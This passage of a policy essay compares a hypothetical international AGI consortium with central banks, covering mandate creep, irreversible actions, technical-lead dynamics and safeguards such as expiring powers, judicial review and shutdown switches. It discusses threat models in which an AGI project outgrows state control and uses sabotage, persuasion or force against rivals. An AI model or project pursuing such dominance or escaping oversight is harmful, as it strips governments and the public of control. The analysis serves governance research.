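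Outsiders could test security, but passing their tests would not prove that a model was secure. Suppose each attempt to steal a model had a 3% chance of success. If testers made 100 independent attempts, there would be about a 5% chance that all of them would fail. The testers might then call the model secure, although a foreign intelligence service that made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in. A skilled attacker would also try methods the testers had not thought of.

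No test could settle whether AGI was beneficial, because people disagree about what a good life is. A consortium's officials could use the word "beneficial" to justify almost any emergency role, much as the ECB could cite its concern for Italy's economy to justify advice on Italy's courts. Officials who wanted esteem for doing their job well could also choose which benefits to talk about. The temptation to expand their role would be stronger than it was for central bankers, since few people could show that a task fell outside the mandate.

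The best reply is that central banks had the same problem where it mattered most, when they rescued banks and markets. They did so to protect financial stability, which nobody measures as clearly as inflation. Tucker thinks officials could write a stability goal that the public could monitor but says they have not yet done so. He knows of only one group in London that tracks financial stability without depending on the financial industry. A consortium would therefore be worse than a central bank setting interest rates, but perhaps not much worse than one rescuing banks.

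### Help that nobody can take back

Most of the Fed's borrowers repaid their loans, and the Bank of England sold the bonds from its 2022 rescue within months. But some uses of AI would have permanent effects. If the consortium published a model so that hospitals could defend themselves, attackers could copy and keep it. If it disabled a country's weapons to prevent a war, it might not be able to restore the balance of power afterward.

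Careful officials would therefore hesitate more than central bankers did before acting for the first time. Once they had acted, however, it might be impossible to restore the old arrangement.

Much of the consortium's help would be easier to reverse than the central banks' was. The consortium could keep its system on its own computers, let a hospital's staff use it for a week and then cut off access. Central banks could not undo some effects of their rescues, since AIG's trading partners kept what they received and depositors learned to expect rescues.

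Powers can also outlast the action that required them. In 2005, the WHO's members gave it permanent authority to declare an international health emergency and recommend responses, partly because its unauthorized measures against SARS had seemed to work. E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, an article by the same scholar, shows that members sometimes reverse such changes. The WHO's members restricted it after a backlash against its handling of swine flu, and the Security Council accepted limits on its blacklist of terrorism suspects after years of protest.

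The article argues that opponents succeed when they can convince others that a measure is out of proportion to the danger. The blacklist punished named people without letting them appeal, and fear of terrorism had faded by the time the dispute peaked. The duties the Council imposed on states seemed less intrusive, and they survived. On this account, a consortium that repaired hospital computers would probably keep its new role, because few people would feel harmed by it. Opponents would have a better chance if it had searched private messages to find the attackers.

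### A monopoly based on law or on a lead

A legislature can change who issues money or take away a central bank's emergency powers. The consortium's position would depend partly on a training ban, which governments could also repeal, and partly on having better technology than anyone else. Repealing the ban would let rivals start training their own models but would not give them the consortium's models, computers or experience.

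Whether a technical lead fades depends on how the leader and its followers interact. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies. The follower copies the leader's technology, which shrinks the lead. But better AI also lets the leader use AI more widely, and the experience it gains improves its AI further.

A simplified version shows how the lead can either shrink or grow. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead in technology and 10 points ahead in use, and copying closes 20% of each gap every year. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other, both shrink to 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 after a year. If each adds 30%, both grow to 10 − 2 + 3 = 11. The lead eventually disappears in the first case but keeps growing in the second, even though followers copy at the same rate in both.

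Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with a wide range of assumptions, and the leader gained a lasting advantage in some but not in others. Wider use of AI or investment in computers could be enough to create that advantage, even without AI that rapidly improved itself. Followers did much better if they acted while the gap was small. Many of the ranges are guesses, so the results do not show how likely either outcome is. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that people can keep it under control.

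Governments would feel less pull toward the consortium if its lead faded, and they could eventually turn to someone else. If the lead grew, that pull would strengthen every year, and a legislature that waited to repeal the ban might find that repeal no longer helped much. Central banks have a milder version of this problem. Congress could change the Fed's powers, but it could not quickly end the world's need for dollars, which comes from decades of trade and borrowing.

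### A project that needs no treasury

Central banks depend heavily on the rest of the state. Courts enforce their claims on collateral, treasuries back them against losses, and police enforce the laws that give central banks their power. A governor who defied parliament would soon lose office. A consortium would start out similarly dependent. Bostrom points out that a government can block an AGI company's products, stop its research or seize it, and governments hosting the consortium's data centers would have much the same physical power over it.

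If the first AGI project could become a world government, as Forethought argues, it might outgrow this dependence. With far more capable AI under its board's control, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, so it would not need taxes. It might build its own army, so it would not need anyone else's police or soldiers. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from building a rival system.

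The argument assumes that progress inside one project is fast and lasting, that the AI reliably obeys the board, and that nobody intervenes in time. Other countries might threaten to go to war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless the leader shared its models. Forethought thinks these threats would be less effective against a consortium than against one country, because the consortium would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

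A consortium could be harder for outsiders to restrain, though Forethought still prefers one because its members could restrain each other. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. That protection is weaker if the largest member can win most votes alone.

#### Outgrowing everyone else

A project might also become dominant without using force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy whose output could pay for more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would speed up as the economy became larger, which the essay models as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output, t is time in years and k sets the pace.

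Suppose the consortium's members produce 60 and the rest of the world produces 40, with k = 0.001 and no trade or copying between them. After ten years, the members produce 150 and the others about 67, so the members' share has risen from 60% to 69%. After fifteen years, the members produce 600 and the others 100, and the members' share is 86%. With ordinary growth at equal rates, their share would have stayed at 60%. The formula cannot hold forever, because the members' output would become infinite before the end of the seventeenth year.

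The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. It also finds that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to leave the others behind, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies it already produces more than half, so a consortium of rich democracies fits the argument better than a single country.

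Copying is the most serious objection. Followers can study the leader's products, train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, or steal secrets. American AI would also be most useful when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are in other countries. If it helped a German factory make better robots, for example, those robots would be in Germany. A leader would have to give up profitable sales to stop this, and its own companies would resist.

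A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if the leader were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, stolen ideas would be out of date before anyone could use them. This argument is strong for secrets that people carry between laboratories, but less convincing for robots and software sold abroad, which buyers could study with their own AI.

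The essay concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. This makes it harder to accept the stronger claim that a project would end up in this position naturally. The project would need rapid progress in software, and then would have to obtain factories, chips and energy without accepting outside conditions, while dozens of frightened governments watched. Nobody can rule this out, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a consortium would do in its first emergency.

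If the consortium became self-supporting, it would still have governments on its board, but they would no longer need their own taxpayers or soldiers. Legislatures gained much of their power because rulers had to ask them for money, and Tucker's constitutional case for independent central banks rests on protecting that power. A government with a share in the consortium could stop asking its legislature for money.

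| Difference | Effect on the pull | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Weaker for officials, stronger for member governments | Powerful governments also supported the ECB's rescues |
| Breadth | Stronger | Money can also pay for almost anything |
| Measurement | Stronger | Financial stability is hard to measure too |
| Reversal | Weaker before the first use, stronger afterward | Much of the help could be temporary |
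| Monopoly | Weaker if the lead fades, stronger if it grows | The world's need for dollars does not rest on law alone |
| Dependence | Similar at first, perhaps much stronger later | Copying and the need for factories could keep the project dependent |

### Safeguards that might carry over

Governments have tried several ways to keep central banks within their mandates. Each could help with an AI consortium, but most would need changes because governments would sit on the consortium's board and its systems could take irreversible actions.

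#### Emergency powers written in advance

According to E-International Relations, international organizations lack proper emergency constitutions, so they tend to improvise outside the law and in secret. In *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?*, Kreuder-Sonnen writes that this left European leaders in the euro crisis to choose between using emergency measures to get around democratic opposition and risking the breakdown of their institutions.

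Founders could not list every emergency that a general tool might help with. They could more easily list what the consortium may do, such as repairing computers at the owner's request, and what it may never do, such as disabling a member's army. They could also set a rule for sharing scarce help, such as helping the hospitals with the most deaths first. Someone other than the board should declare an emergency, because the declaration would give board members more power.

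The consortium's rules would have to leave officials room for judgment. Bostrom compares governing fast-moving AI to a military campaign, in which commanders cannot wait for new regulations before they act. A short list of permitted actions would let officials use their judgment without letting them choose their own task.

#### Approval by elected governments

In central banking, a finance minister's approval adds an elected official to a decision that unelected ones would otherwise make alone. A consortium's board already represents governments, so another vote by the same ministers would add little. National parliaments and the countries where the system would operate would still have no say.

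The consortium could act for a few days with the consent of the country receiving help, but would then stop unless enough of its members' parliaments approved. Small groups of legislators would need security clearance, since the consortium might be unable to explain an ongoing attack publicly. Requiring every parliament to agree would let one country block help for another, so a majority that did not depend on the largest member would work better.

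A vote three days after the consortium acts is a suitable safeguard for repairs and other help that it can stop. Such a vote would come too late for the release of a model, which cannot be undone. Permanent actions would need approval beforehand, even if that caused delay.

#### Expiry dates

Voting rules can preserve emergency powers long after an emergency. Kreuder-Sonnen observes that requirements for large majorities protect existing decisions from reversal. If repealing a power took two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block repeal with its 52%. The treaty should therefore let emergency powers lapse automatically and require a large majority to extend them, such as two-thirds, so that members with just over a third of the votes could end them.

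Emergency access to the technology should also expire by default. Members could issue temporary access codes for each emergency, and the consortium's system would stop working for that purpose on the final day unless they issued new ones. Expiring codes would not disable copies of the model that people had already made.

Forethought's plan also limits the whole arrangement to five years after AGI arrives, and an expert committee would, if necessary, decide when that had happened. If progress is as fast as Forethought fears, five years could be far too long, because the project might by then be too powerful to renegotiate with. A deadline tied to earlier signs, such as AI doing most of the project's own research, would be safer.

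#### Narrow goals that outsiders can check

The founders could replace "beneficial" with a smaller set of duties, such as building and testing models, reporting every serious security failure and answering requests for emergency help within a fixed time. Outside testers would need access to the models and the right to publish at least a summary of their findings.

Measuring performance can distort behavior, because officials judged on speed may neglect difficult requests. But even imperfect figures could reveal misuse. If a member with 30% of the damage received 80% of the emergency help, other countries would at least know to ask why.

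Measurable goals would work best with a mandate limited to research. The more public services the consortium ran, the more goals it would need, and the more easily officials could excuse failure at one by pointing to success at another.

#### Judicial review

Courts have been cautious about stopping rescues. As *Sovereign Lender of Last Resort Role of the ECB* notes, the European Court of Justice accepted the ECB's 2012 bond-buying offer even though the offer had no size limit. But the same court helped restrain the Security Council in 2008, when it struck down European measures that carried out the Council's sanctions against terrorism suspects, in the first of the Kadi judgments. The court had no direct authority over the Council, but the Council needed European cooperation to make its sanctions work in Europe.

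That ruling came seven years after the attacks of 2001. A court for the consortium would have to decide within days and review permanent actions before the consortium took them. International organizations usually have immunity in national courts, so the treaty would have to specify which court could hear a case. It would also have to let outsiders sue, including countries the consortium refused to help, and give judges access to secret evidence.

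The Kadi judgment worked because the UN Security Council needed European governments to carry out its decisions. If the consortium's systems could act without governments, a judge's order might have no practical effect. Someone would have to give courts a way to stop the technology, for instance by obliging founders to withhold their parts of an encrypted model or shut down a data center when a court told them to.

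Forethought's shutdown switches could serve this purpose, but its plan does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, a single government might stop the rescue of another country's hospitals. If six founders had to agree, the United States and three allies could defy the court and keep the system running.
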